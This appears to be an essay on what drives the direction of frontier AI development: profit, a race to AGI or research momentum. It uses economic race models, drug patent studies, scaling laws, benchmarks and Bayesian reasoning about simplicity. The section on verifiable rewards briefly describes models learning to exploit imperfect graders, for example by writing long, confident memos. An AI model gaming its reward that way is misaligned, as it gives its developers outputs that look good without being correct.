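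These figures are calibrated assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the three developers would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The 7.5% is therefore whatever the other two reasons leave unexplained. If the model omits a factor that makes real developers hurry, such as researchers' enthusiasm, that factor's effect is wrongly attributed to the contest.

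The result also depends on the danger being high. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and shared risk push research past 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the danger is 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure should be higher here because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff.

The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership. Even a large share for the contest would therefore show only that developers care about the order of arrival, and they might care about it just for the money. It would not show that they race for power, status or safety.

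The model predicts that developers who care about being first will keep their methods secret, which is fairly easy to observe. If every developer published its findings immediately, no one could get ahead and the contest would disappear. In the model, audits alone wouldn't slow developers down, and neither would the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

### When rivals would rather wait

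Two other models from 2026 disagree about how hard it is to avoid a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies raises the share devoted to speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Presumably they carry on because a company that quits is still exposed to the risks its rivals take.

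Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. They study two companies that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but a disaster ends both companies' profits. In an equilibrium, neither company would gain by changing its strategy alone. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type they study. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but mutual restraint is one. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

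So companies can be strong rivals and still show restraint, and developers' calls for a slowdown in 2026 don't by themselves refute the race explanation. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### Moving together without racing

All these models assume that companies respond to each other. The main objection to the race explanation is that they may only seem to. If a new method makes programming agents possible, five developers might start building them in the same year even if none of them cared what the others were doing.

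Drug research offers a good test because it looks so much like a race. Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, and by the late 1990s there were at least 12 oral drugs of the same type. For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten drug companies, covering more than 17 years of spending on individual research programmes. Cockburn later described the study more plainly in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999), a chapter in an Office of Health Economics book, where he compared a drug race to the Klondike gold rush.

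If drug research works like a gold rush, companies should increase spending on the same kind of drug together, and in response to each other. A company should also do worse when its rivals do well, because each discovery leaves fewer for the rest.

Cockburn and Henderson needed to know when new scientific opportunities appeared so that they could tell whether companies were responding to rivals or to new science. Their most successful method was to find the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treat each one as news that might have prompted companies to invest. They also accounted for demand.

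Neither prediction held up. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. Its sales of that type of drug had a small effect. Spending was only weakly correlated between companies, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for scientific opportunities. Companies also tended to be more productive when their rivals were. If a company's competitors produced 10% more important patents per dollar than average, the company itself produced about 2% more. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as a sign that companies learn from each other's discoveries.

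This is fairly strong evidence against a simple gold rush in drug discovery, but it doesn't rule out racing. Cockburn points out that spending would also look unrelated if laggards gave up when a rival got too far ahead. The sample was small and covered drug discovery but not the later clinical trials. Drug research also has many prizes, since different patients do better on different drugs, whereas people who believe in a race to AGI expect one enormous prize. IPWatchdog reports that a later, broader study found patent races to be "prevalent and important for firm innovation."

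A similar test on AI would need data on how much computing power and how many staff each developer assigned to mathematics, video, programming and other areas over several years. Company totals wouldn't be enough, because a developer can move half its video team to programming without changing the total. Researchers would also need the dates when new methods became known, a separate measure of what customers wanted, and a rough idea of when each developer learned of its rivals' progress. Even then, five or ten developers are too few for a convincing statistical result.

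A developer might copy a rival's advance only because it shows that a method works, and not because the developer wants to be first. One way to test for this is to compare how developers react to similar advances by a rival and by a university, since both show that a method works but only the rival threatens to win. If developers react about equally to both, the race explanation loses much of its support.

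### From speed to direction

In most race models, all developers race toward the same goal. Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model builds the same AI, and Gan measures capability as a single number from 0 to 1. These models can explain why developers hurry or neglect safety, but not why a developer would focus on programming rather than law.

To do that, a model needs at least two projects that differ in difficulty and value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a drug treatment 6, but whichever is invented second loses half its value because people need it less. Inventing the vaccine first is better for society because the total value is 13 instead of 11.

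Now suppose that the treatment is twice as easy to invent and that a short delay does no harm. Two companies would both start with the vaccine. With four or more companies, each would gain by switching to the treatment, because someone else will probably win the race for the vaccine. Adding competitors changes what the companies work on, even though the value and difficulty of each project stay the same.

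Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect during the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that the best allocation for society would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines. Most of the gap arose because companies expected to earn only part of a vaccine's value to society. Only a small part, estimated at 10.2%, would have remained if companies had earned the full value. In this case racing changed the direction of research, but ordinary commercial incentives mattered much more.

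Racing can also crowd researchers into the same problem. In an example from Hopenhayn and Squintani, two researchers choose between a more valuable problem and a less valuable one. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving whichever problem they choose, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it. Splitting up is better unless one problem is worth at least twice as much as the other. But if the first to solve a problem gets all the reward, both will choose the more valuable problem once it is worth a third more than the other. This could help explain why so much effort goes into programming and so little into management or law.

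These models support a race explanation of direction, but they need outside information about which projects are quick and which are valuable. The research explanation accounts for part of the direction if programming is quick because a computer can check the results, and the commercial explanation does if programming is valuable because businesses pay for it.

In the race to AGI, unlike in the vaccine example, one capability can help a developer reach the next. A developer that cares mainly about reaching AGI first should rank capabilities by how much time they save in getting there. It should put automated AI research at the top, followed by programming, which is a large part of that research. It should pursue mathematics if the training improves reasoning in general, or if a famous proof would bring status. Cheaper models should matter to it mainly because they free computing power for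 research. Video should be among the first projects it cuts, unless it thinks that learning from video is itself a route to AGI.

A developer's position in the race should matter as well. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that followers are more likely than leaders to choose a risky line of research. If AI developers behave the same way, the unusual bets should come mostly from companies that are behind but still think they can win.

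The race explanation would be hard to defend if developers near the front regularly gave up research capacity for ordinary profits, or helped their closest rivals speed up. SpaceX's decision to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic looks like an example, unless xAI had already concluded that it could not catch up.

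## The research explanation: following what works

The research explanation holds that a field's existing methods largely determine its direction. AI developers may make similar choices because they have read the same papers, just as new science explained what little the drug companies' spending had in common. Researchers may still want money or fame, but these motives rarely determine which problem they work on next. They usually get that idea from a method that has just succeeded.

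### Bottlenecks and paradigms

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, accepted that the ultimate incentives for invention are economic, but thought them too general to explain much. Every company always wants lower costs, so that wish can't explain why it attempts one improvement before another. He argued that engineers find many of their problems in the machinery they work with. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part becomes the obvious one to improve. Such imbalances are among the "focusing devices" of his subtitle.

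One of his examples is the bicycle craze of the 1890s. Manufacturers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool that others had used on soft metal parts such as salt shaker caps. The tool worked so fast that the drills cutting the inside of the hub couldn't keep up. Manufacturers then adopted a drill with a channel for oil, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the chips. Demand for bicycles explains why manufacturers cared about hubs, but not why they improved the drill next.

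*Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) applied a similar idea to whole fields. A technological paradigm is engineers' shared understanding of which problems matter, how to attack them and what counts as an improvement. Work within a paradigm tends to follow a trajectory, in which the same few characteristics get better year after year. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of electronics. Engineers who built circuits from glass valves worried about heat loss, the vacuum, size and reliability. With solid-state components, the basis of the microchip, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization mattered far more.

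*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) derives the testable consequence that trajectories should look alike under different market conditions and break when the underlying knowledge changes. Lasting changes in prices or demand can still affect which paradigm wins when more than one is available.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increased. If size and data grow along with computing power $C$, the error is roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, because $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. The gain is small, but a developer could forecast it before spending the money, which is unusual in research.

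Scaling laws made the result of building a bigger version of the current model fairly predictable, whereas a new design might fail. They also favoured one general model trained on a huge amount of text over separate systems for law or medicine. But the lower average error they predicted could mean better code or better contracts, so scaling laws explain why developers built large general models much better than they explain what developers then trained those models to do.

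The approach has changed a lot since then. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same computing power, because Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, whose results improved with more practice on graded tasks and with more time to reason before answering. Such practice requires tasks that a person or a program can grade, so developers have to choose subjects much more deliberately than they did in 2020.

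### Answers that a computer can check

Verifiable rewards push that choice towards programming and mathematics, because even a fairly good substitute for a perfect check can reward many wrong attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten and makes 100 attempts. A perfect check rewards only the 10 good attempts. A grader that is right 90% of the time rewards 9 of the good attempts, but also 9 of the 90 bad ones, so half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model succeeds only one time in a hundred, more than nine in ten of the attempts the same grader rewards are wrong.

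A grader may also make systematic mistakes. If it gives higher scores to long, confident legal memos, the model learns to write them. Human experts might grade better, but grading 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take them 25,000 hours at 15 minutes per attempt.

DeepSeek described this problem when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It trained an early version on subjects such as mathematics and programming, using simple rules to check the answers. It did not use a neural network as the grader because the model being trained might learn to exploit it. This is fairly direct evidence that ease of checking influenced what one developer trained on.

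Programs can now check more than exam answers. Lean, for example, can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. This could help explain why developers moved on to research mathematics, which has few buyers.

Verifiability doesn't explain everything about training, though, because developers can pay to make other work checkable. For example, an engineer can build a mock expenses system, have the model file a report in it, and test whether each box contains the right figure. Verifiability therefore depends partly on the subject and partly on investment, and someone still has to decide which subjects are worth that investment.

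### Research as a scored contest

Researchers need to convince each other that a method is an improvement, and they usually do it with benchmarks. In *AI as a Sport* (2024), Will Orr and Edward Kang trace this habit to a collection of handwritten characters that researchers shared in the 1960s. A US government effort in the 1980s made shared tests a standard way to judge progress. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations, then strengthened the idea that the aim of research is to get the top score.

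Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, call benchmarks "coordination devices". A successful benchmark gives researchers a shared definition of progress and a rough plan for what to do next, even if they have never met. Effort then concentrates on areas with good benchmarks, which for AI agents mostly means programming. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum behind one kind of model and narrow the search for others.

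*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The spending doesn't show that OpenAI was following its researchers' own interests, because a high score is good advertising even though few customers need help with visual puzzles.

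Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarking and concluded that commercial and competitive pressures shape it. A benchmark is therefore better evidence for the research explanation if academics wrote it before anyone was selling the capability it measures. Because the review covers only critical studies, it can't show how common the problems are.

### The chips that happened to be available

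A method also needs computers that can run it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is deep neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but it took decades for the networks to be widely accepted.

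Much of the delay came from the hardware. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, can do many of these multiplications at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two of those cores and four graphics chips.

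This kind of success reinforces itself. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods they expect to last. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for mainstream networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which might be better than today's standard language models but lack efficient hardware.

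This account persuasively explains why some methods win, although Hooker admits that nobody can easily test what would have happened with different chips. It explains less about which capabilities developers pursue, since they can use the same chips to train a model on software or contracts.

### What researchers want to work on

Experienced AI researchers are scarce enough to have a choice of employers, and some decide partly based on what they will be allowed to work on. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company working on "world models", his preferred alternative to language models.

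Employers respond to such preferences. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) lists attracting talent among the reasons technology companies published so much of their research. A company might support work on famous mathematical problems for the same reason, even if no customer had asked for it.

Two well-known departures don't show how often researchers choose this way. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats a figure that 70% of new doctoral graduates go straight into industry, but they may go for the pay or the computing power as much as for the problems. Employers also set limits. According to Klinger and colleagues, Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models ended in the dismissal of two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. (Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation.)

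### Is AI research getting narrower?

If researchers mostly follow what works, their work should cluster around successful methods. Klinger and colleagues looked for this clustering in an analysis revised in January 2022, using papers up to August 2020 from a large public preprint archive. They used an algorithm to identify topics from words that appear together in abstracts, and kept 557. They then measured how evenly research was spread across these topics and how much the topics differed from each other.

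On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. It fell afterwards in only some of their checks, so "stagnated" in their abstract describes the results better than "narrowing" in their title.

In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. The gap was much less clear in a comparison of 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020 that allowed for how much each one published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5.

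Some of the organisations with the narrowest research were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. A purely commercial account doesn't easily explain this, because universities don't depend on selling AI products. The commercial explanation fits the evidence on applications better. Companies published relatively more on advertising and product recommendations, and academics more on medical scans and ethics.

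Newer studies find more concentration. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021. Papers became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012 and less evenly spread after that, so concentration begins in their data when diversity starts rising quickly in Klinger's. The two teams used different collections of papers. In Klinger's preprints, 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012, and some of the early growth in diversity may reflect new groups of researchers starting to post preprints.

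Zhou and colleagues also found that countries tend to become strong in topics close to their existing strengths, where two topics are close if the same authors write about both. This supports the idea that researchers build on what they know, although the finding is about countries rather than companies.

Both collections end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The share of papers with "language model" among their extracted keywords rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science papers are becoming more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers have stayed about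 as varied as they were.

The timing of the surge is ambiguous. Large language models had existed for several years by 2022, when ChatGPT showed both that they worked well and that the public wanted them. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, fit the research explanation somewhat better. There were almost no papers about them before 2021. The number rose to about 128 in 2022, after researchers published an influential version of the method, and reached about 2,100 in 2025.

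All of these studies count published papers, so they miss some research that companies keep private. They also measure the topics and methods researchers write about rather than the capabilities developers train.

### What the explanation predicts

If methods set the direction of AI development, developers with similar methods, chips and staff should converge on the same capabilities, even if they have different owners. They should also make progress first where success is easy to measure, even if customers would pay more for something else.

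Programming and mathematics fit this explanation easily. Cheaper models do too, because the cost of reaching a fixed score is a simple number to reduce. If the explanation is right, automated AI research should start with the tasks that have a score, such as making a training run faster, and only later extend to judging which questions are worth asking.

Video generation is harder to explain this way. It has no pass-or-fail test, but researchers had a method that worked, diffusion, so the explanation predicts that developers would try video. It doesn't predict that a developer would drop video while the method was still improving.

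This explanation would be less likely if developers with the same methods kept moving in different directions, or if development changed direction to follow customers' spending without any new method. Convergence alone supports the explanation only moderately, because developers who share methods often share customers too.

### Money and methods

A supporter of the commercial explanation can object that many lines of research work a little, and funding determines which of them anyone can scale up. A scaling law gives a forecast, but somebody still has to pay for the chips. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites a finding that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. Hooker's history also supports this objection. Specialised chips for neural networks died out in the 1990s partly because they had no consumer market, and manufacturers now build such chips because neural networks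 make money.

Defenders of this explanation reply that money can buy progress only where a method exists. Employers would have paid for an automated lawyer in 1995, but nobody knew how to build one. In the 1980s Japan's government funded its "fifth generation" computer project, which Hooker lists among several machines designed for logic programming, an approach to AI based on explicit rules. The funding paid for the computers but didn't turn that approach into general AI.

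The reply is right about what was possible, and it explains fairly well why programming came before law. It explains less about 2026, when developers have workable methods for programming, mathematics, office tasks and video. Developers can also pay to make new subjects trainable, and existing methods don't explain why a developer would do that for law before architecture, for example.

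## Why the simplest explanation does not win by being simple

Profit, a race to AGI, and the habits of researchers each explain part of the pattern. Profit is the simplest explanation, because frontier developers are companies and companies seek profit. But simplicity alone is not a reason to drop the other two. They would seem unnecessary only if profit were enough to explain what developers build.

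A supporter of the race explanation can argue just as briefly that frontier developers are rivals and rivals want to win, so customers need not be part of the explanation. A supporter of the research explanation can say that researchers build on what works and that nothing more is needed. None of these arguments gives a reason to start with the explanation it supports and treat the others as extras.

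All three rely on Occam's razor, the principle that people should not assume more than they need to. In modern versions, simplicity usually counts in a theory's favor only if other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes the biologist Kent Holsinger, who thought that rival hypotheses rarely explain the same facts equally well. Other things are not equal here, because the commercial explanation accounts better for cheaper models and the research explanation for why programming came before law.

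### What to count

Which of two theories is simpler depends on what one counts. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, gives the example of psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately care only about themselves. The rival view is that they sometimes care about others too. Egoism is simpler if one counts motives, because it has one kind of ultimate motive instead of two. But to explain why people help each other, an egoist has to add that they expect to benefit from helping, so egoism is less simple if one counts the beliefs it attributes to people.

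The claim that "it's all profit" also needs extra assumptions. To explain a large research mathematics team, its supporters have to add that executives expect proofs to impress investors or improve products, while the race explanation needs little more than the fact that a computer can check a proof. The profit explanation is the simpler one for cheaper models, because any company wants lower costs. Supporters of the race explanation have to add that the developer plans to spend the savings on research.

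Counting adjustable numbers gives another ranking. Suppose that a developer's effort on a capability follows the formula

$$\text{effort} = a \times \text{expected revenue} + b \times \text{time saved in reaching AGI}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that researchers would estimate from data. The profit-only account fixes $b$ at 0, so it has one adjustable number and the mixed account has two. But fixing $b$ at 0 is a strong assumption, and the mixed account doesn't make it. The profit-only account is simpler if simplicity means fewer adjustable numbers, and less simple if it means fewer assumptions.

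Counting words is the least useful way to measure an explanation's simplicity. "Companies seek profit" is short partly because English has the word "profit". If English also had a single word for "profit or victory", an account with both motives would be equally short. Sober illustrates this with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. In a language with "grue" but no word for green, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than the claim that emeralds stay green.

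Sometimes both sides of a dispute claim to have the simpler theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a long argument over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others can see. Sceptics credit chimpanzees with one fewer mental ability. Their opponents reply that this ability explains many experiments that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Supporters of the profit-only account often make the second kind of argument, because "profit" seems to explain every decision.

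### Bayes's rule

Even if everyone agreed on which explanation was simplest, they would need a reason to think its simplicity made it more credible. Sober's later book *Ockham's Razors* (2015) argues that simplicity alone does not make a theory more credible. As Steel (2016) explains in a review of the book, simplicity matters only when it accompanies something else that does, and whether it does so depends on the facts of the case.

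Bayes's rule shows what that something else could be. It gives the odds between two explanations after new evidence:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

Here $S$ is a simpler explanation, $M$ is a more complicated one that can't be true at the same time, and $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if $M$ is true than if $S$ is. Simplicity can change the result only through one of these fractions.

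A general preference for simplicity is a poor basis for setting the prior odds. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities, but Karl Popper objected that a special case can never be more probable than the general claim that includes it. The profit-only account is the special case $b = 0$ of the formula above, so Popper's objection applies unless the mixed account rules out that value. Even if it does, Sober sees no reason why $b$ should be more likely to be exactly zero than not. He compares expecting zero to expecting a sharp dart dropped onto a mile-long line to land exactly at the start. A supporter of the commercial explanation can avoid this problem by claiming only that $b$ is small.

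Simplicity can more plausibly affect the likelihood ratio. Sober imagines two students looking out at a lake, who both think they see a sailboat with a red sail. They may be looking at the same object or at two different ones. Suppose that each object on the lake has a one in ten chance of being such a boat, and that neither student makes mistakes. The chance that both have this thought is 1 in 10 if they are looking at the same object, and 1 in 100 if they are looking at different ones. The simpler explanation, that there is one object, therefore makes the evidence ten times as probable.

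The simplest explanation may still be wrong. If there are six objects on the lake and two students each pick one at random, the odds start at 5 to 1 against their picking the same one, and the evidence changes them to 2 to 1 in favour. With 21 objects, the odds start at 20 to 1 against, and the same evidence only reduces them to 2 to 1 against.

When several developers start building programming agents in the same year, a common cause would make the coincidence more probable than unrelated decisions would. But that cause could be either a shared method or shared customers.

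### Simpler can mean more precise

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, define simplicity in a way that does connect it with evidence. They call a hypothesis simpler if it gives high probability to a few outcomes and low probability to the rest. Suppose a friend who likes pranks keeps tossing a coin and getting heads. A two-headed coin can only land heads, while a fair coin can produce any sequence. Each head therefore doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin, so five in a row multiply them by 32, though a single tail would rule it out.

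Jefferys and Berger's main example is the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers in the 1920s put the unexplained shift at 41.6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Defenders of Newton could also match the observation, for instance by adding a ring of matter around the sun and choosing its mass to fit, but they could have matched a shift of 10 or −30 in the same way. Jefferys and Berger calculate that the observation favours Einstein by 28.6 to 1, although both theories are consistent with it.

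That figure depends on how widely the adjustable theory spreads its predictions, which is partly a guess, so they also tried other spreads. The ratio never fell below about 27.8, and it was still at least 15 under much weaker assumptions about the shape of the spread.

General relativity wins over Newton's theory on precision, though it is less simple in the everyday sense because its mathematics is much harder. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that Bayesian statistics penalizes an adjustable theory because it averages over all the settings the theory allows, instead of using only the best-fitting one. A person who follows Bayes's rule therefore doesn't need to add a separate preference for simple theories.

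### When evidence outweighs a head start

Suppose someone gives 4 to 1 odds to the view that profit alone decides what a certain developer builds, over the view that profit and racing both matter. They then learn that the developer keeps its new training methods secret, has moved its best staff to automated AI research, and has turned down a profitable contract so that it could keep its chips for training. Suppose each of these facts is three times as likely if racing also matters.

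The odds for the profit-only account start at 4 to 1 and fall to 4 to 3, then 4 to 9, and finally 4 to 27, so its probability drops from 80% to about 13%. Three fairly weak pieces of evidence have more than cancelled its initial advantage. The simpler account would have needed prior odds of more than 27 to 1 to remain the more probable one.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the observations are independent. If either account is true, learning one of the facts must not change the probability of the others. In Sober's example, this condition fails if Beth tells Al about the boat, because his thought is then no longer separate evidence. The effect can be large:

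| How the three observations relate | Combined likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability of the profit-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 27 to 4 against it | 13% |
| Overlapping, so that the second and third add a ratio of only 1.5 each | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 27 to 16 against it | 37% |
| Three reports of the same fact | 3 | 4 to 3 for it | 57% |

Separate pieces of evidence about a company often come from the same source. A chief executive's speech, a company blog post and a letter to investors may all repeat one message from the communications team. Three articles about a secret project may all depend on the same anonymous employee.

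The numbers are also uncertain. The prior odds in the lake example came from counting the objects on the lake, but nobody can count how often profit alone drives an AI company. Researchers who study single decisions have ways to grade evidence, though they can rarely justify a ratio of exactly 3. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how strong a preference for simplicity would have to be to outweigh a given amount of evidence.

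### Explanations that fit everything

Like "demand", "profit" can be defined broadly enough to fit almost anything. If it includes any gain at any time, then a famous proof counts as profitable because it might attract talent, and a video app that loses money counts as profitable because it might teach the company something. "Race" can be defined just as broadly, because almost any decision by a company with competitors might help it against one of them.

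Suppose a developer has spare computing power and will choose one of four projects. Under the narrow commercial explanation, it will pick the project it expects to earn or save the most money within three years. Under the narrow race explanation, it will pick the one it expects to get it to AGI soonest. The percentages below are invented, but they roughly match each explanation's predictions.

| Project chosen | Narrow commercial | Narrow race | Stretched "profit" | Stretched "race" |
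|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models | 50% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Video generation | 30% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Automated AI research | 15% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Research mathematics | 5% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

If the developer chooses cheaper models, the evidence favours the narrow commercial explanation over the narrow race explanation by 50 to 15, or about 3 to 1. If it chooses automated AI research, the evidence favours the narrow race explanation by 4 to 1. The ratio between the two stretched versions is 1 to 1 whatever the developer chooses, so its choice cannot be evidence for one over the other.

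Stretching an explanation protects it from surprises. If the developer chooses research mathematics, the result favors stretched "profit" over the narrow version by 5 to 1. But if the developer chooses cheaper models, the result favors the narrow version by 2 to 1, because the stretched version gave that choice no special probability. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice Jeffreys Already Did It* quotes Jeffreys on this trade-off: precise predictions are more likely to turn out wrong, but "they tell us much more if they are found right."

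In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few causes or mechanisms, and parsimonious by constraints if it fits few possible outcomes. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. An explanation based on a stretched definition of "profit" has only one component but fits almost any outcome, so matching the evidence gives it little support.

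Companies do invest for distant gains, so an explanation stretched to include such gains can be true. But as with demand, its supporters need separate evidence that the developer expected a particular gain before it made its choice. Without such evidence, each extra assumption makes the account less probable. If an account needs three independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight.

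### Why one cause has no special claim

Whether to start by assuming a single cause depends on what people already know. Dubova and colleagues compare an untested drug with aspirin. Most untested drugs do nothing, so "no effect" is a sensible starting point. Aspirin is known to affect the body, so it is more reasonable to expect several side effects.

Markets influenced the direction of railroad invention, racing shifted some Covid-19 research from vaccines to treatments, and bottlenecks guided bicycle makers' choice of what to improve next. It would be surprising if any of these influences had no effect on AI companies, which employ thousands of people with different motives. *Rival Visions of Parsimony* makes a related point about political science, arguing that the hard sciences' idea of a world governed by simple laws doesn't carry over to social science. Simple theories can still be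 useful there for highlighting patterns and making testable predictions.

Leaving out a real cause can also distort the apparent effect of the others. In an example from Dubova and colleagues, LEGO sets for older children can look more expensive, less expensive or no different, depending on which other factors, such as the number and weight of the pieces, the analysis includes. Programming has both eager customers and tests that a computer can run, so a study that measured only customers' spending would probably attribute some of the tests' effect to customers.

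The most complicated account is not necessarily the best either. Dubova and colleagues also report little evidence that complex models predict human behaviour, such as whether offenders will reoffend, better than models with a few important variables. An account with ten causes could fit every past decision of five AI developers and still fail to predict the next one.

### What parsimony can still do

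Adding too many causes risks overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. Statisticians have formulas for deciding when an addition is worthwhile. The one Hirotugu Akaike proposed in 1973 estimates how well a model will predict new data, subtracting a penalty for each adjustable number. To offset the penalty, a new adjustable number has to make the existing data at least 2.7 times as probable. A stricter formula, the Bayesian information criterion, requires a factor equal to the square root of the number of observations, or about 4.5 for 20 company decisions. Both formulas work best with much more data than a handful of AI developers can provide, so they are only a rough guide here.

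The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If expected sales predict a product launch just as well without any mention of rivals, applying the razor of silence means leaving rivals out of the explanation. The razor of denial also involves concluding that rivals had no influence, which doesn't follow from the fit alone.

Withholding judgment isn't always right either. Velasco (2018), in a review of *Ockham's Razors*, gives the example of a ticket in a large, fair lottery. Nothing distinguishes it from the other tickets, but its owner should still believe that it will lose. Similarly, people can reject a story about a developer's motives that fits the facts if it was improbable to begin with.

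An explanation of why AI developers work on research mathematics should include researchers' desire for status only if it helps to predict something, for example that developers will choose famous problems over obscure ones that are just as difficult and useful for training. If investors' love of publicity predicts the same choices equally well, status adds nothing and should be left out until someone finds a case where the two predictions differ.

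## Where the explanations overlap and what evidence can separate them

A company may want to be first to win customers, and it may want customers to fund the chips it uses in the race. A developer that cared only about money would therefore make many of the same choices as one that cared only about reaching AGI first.

### Falling behind costs money

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly a model loses business to newer ones. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from nearly every developer and can switch between them by changing one name in their code. The paper reconstructs weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, and calls a version "frontier" if its capability was in the top tenth of those on sale when it arrived.

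The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in the twelve weeks after its fourth week on sale. After a year it had about 4% of its starting share. The likely cause was better alternatives, since a finished model doesn't wear out and developers rarely changed their prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and that the developer's own newer versions took 10% to 14%.

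The decline was much faster in some uses than in others. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, where people chat with invented characters. In translation it didn't fall at all. Zhang and colleagues explain most of these differences with a simple formula:

$$\text{yearly rate of loss} = \theta \times (1 - s) \times g$$

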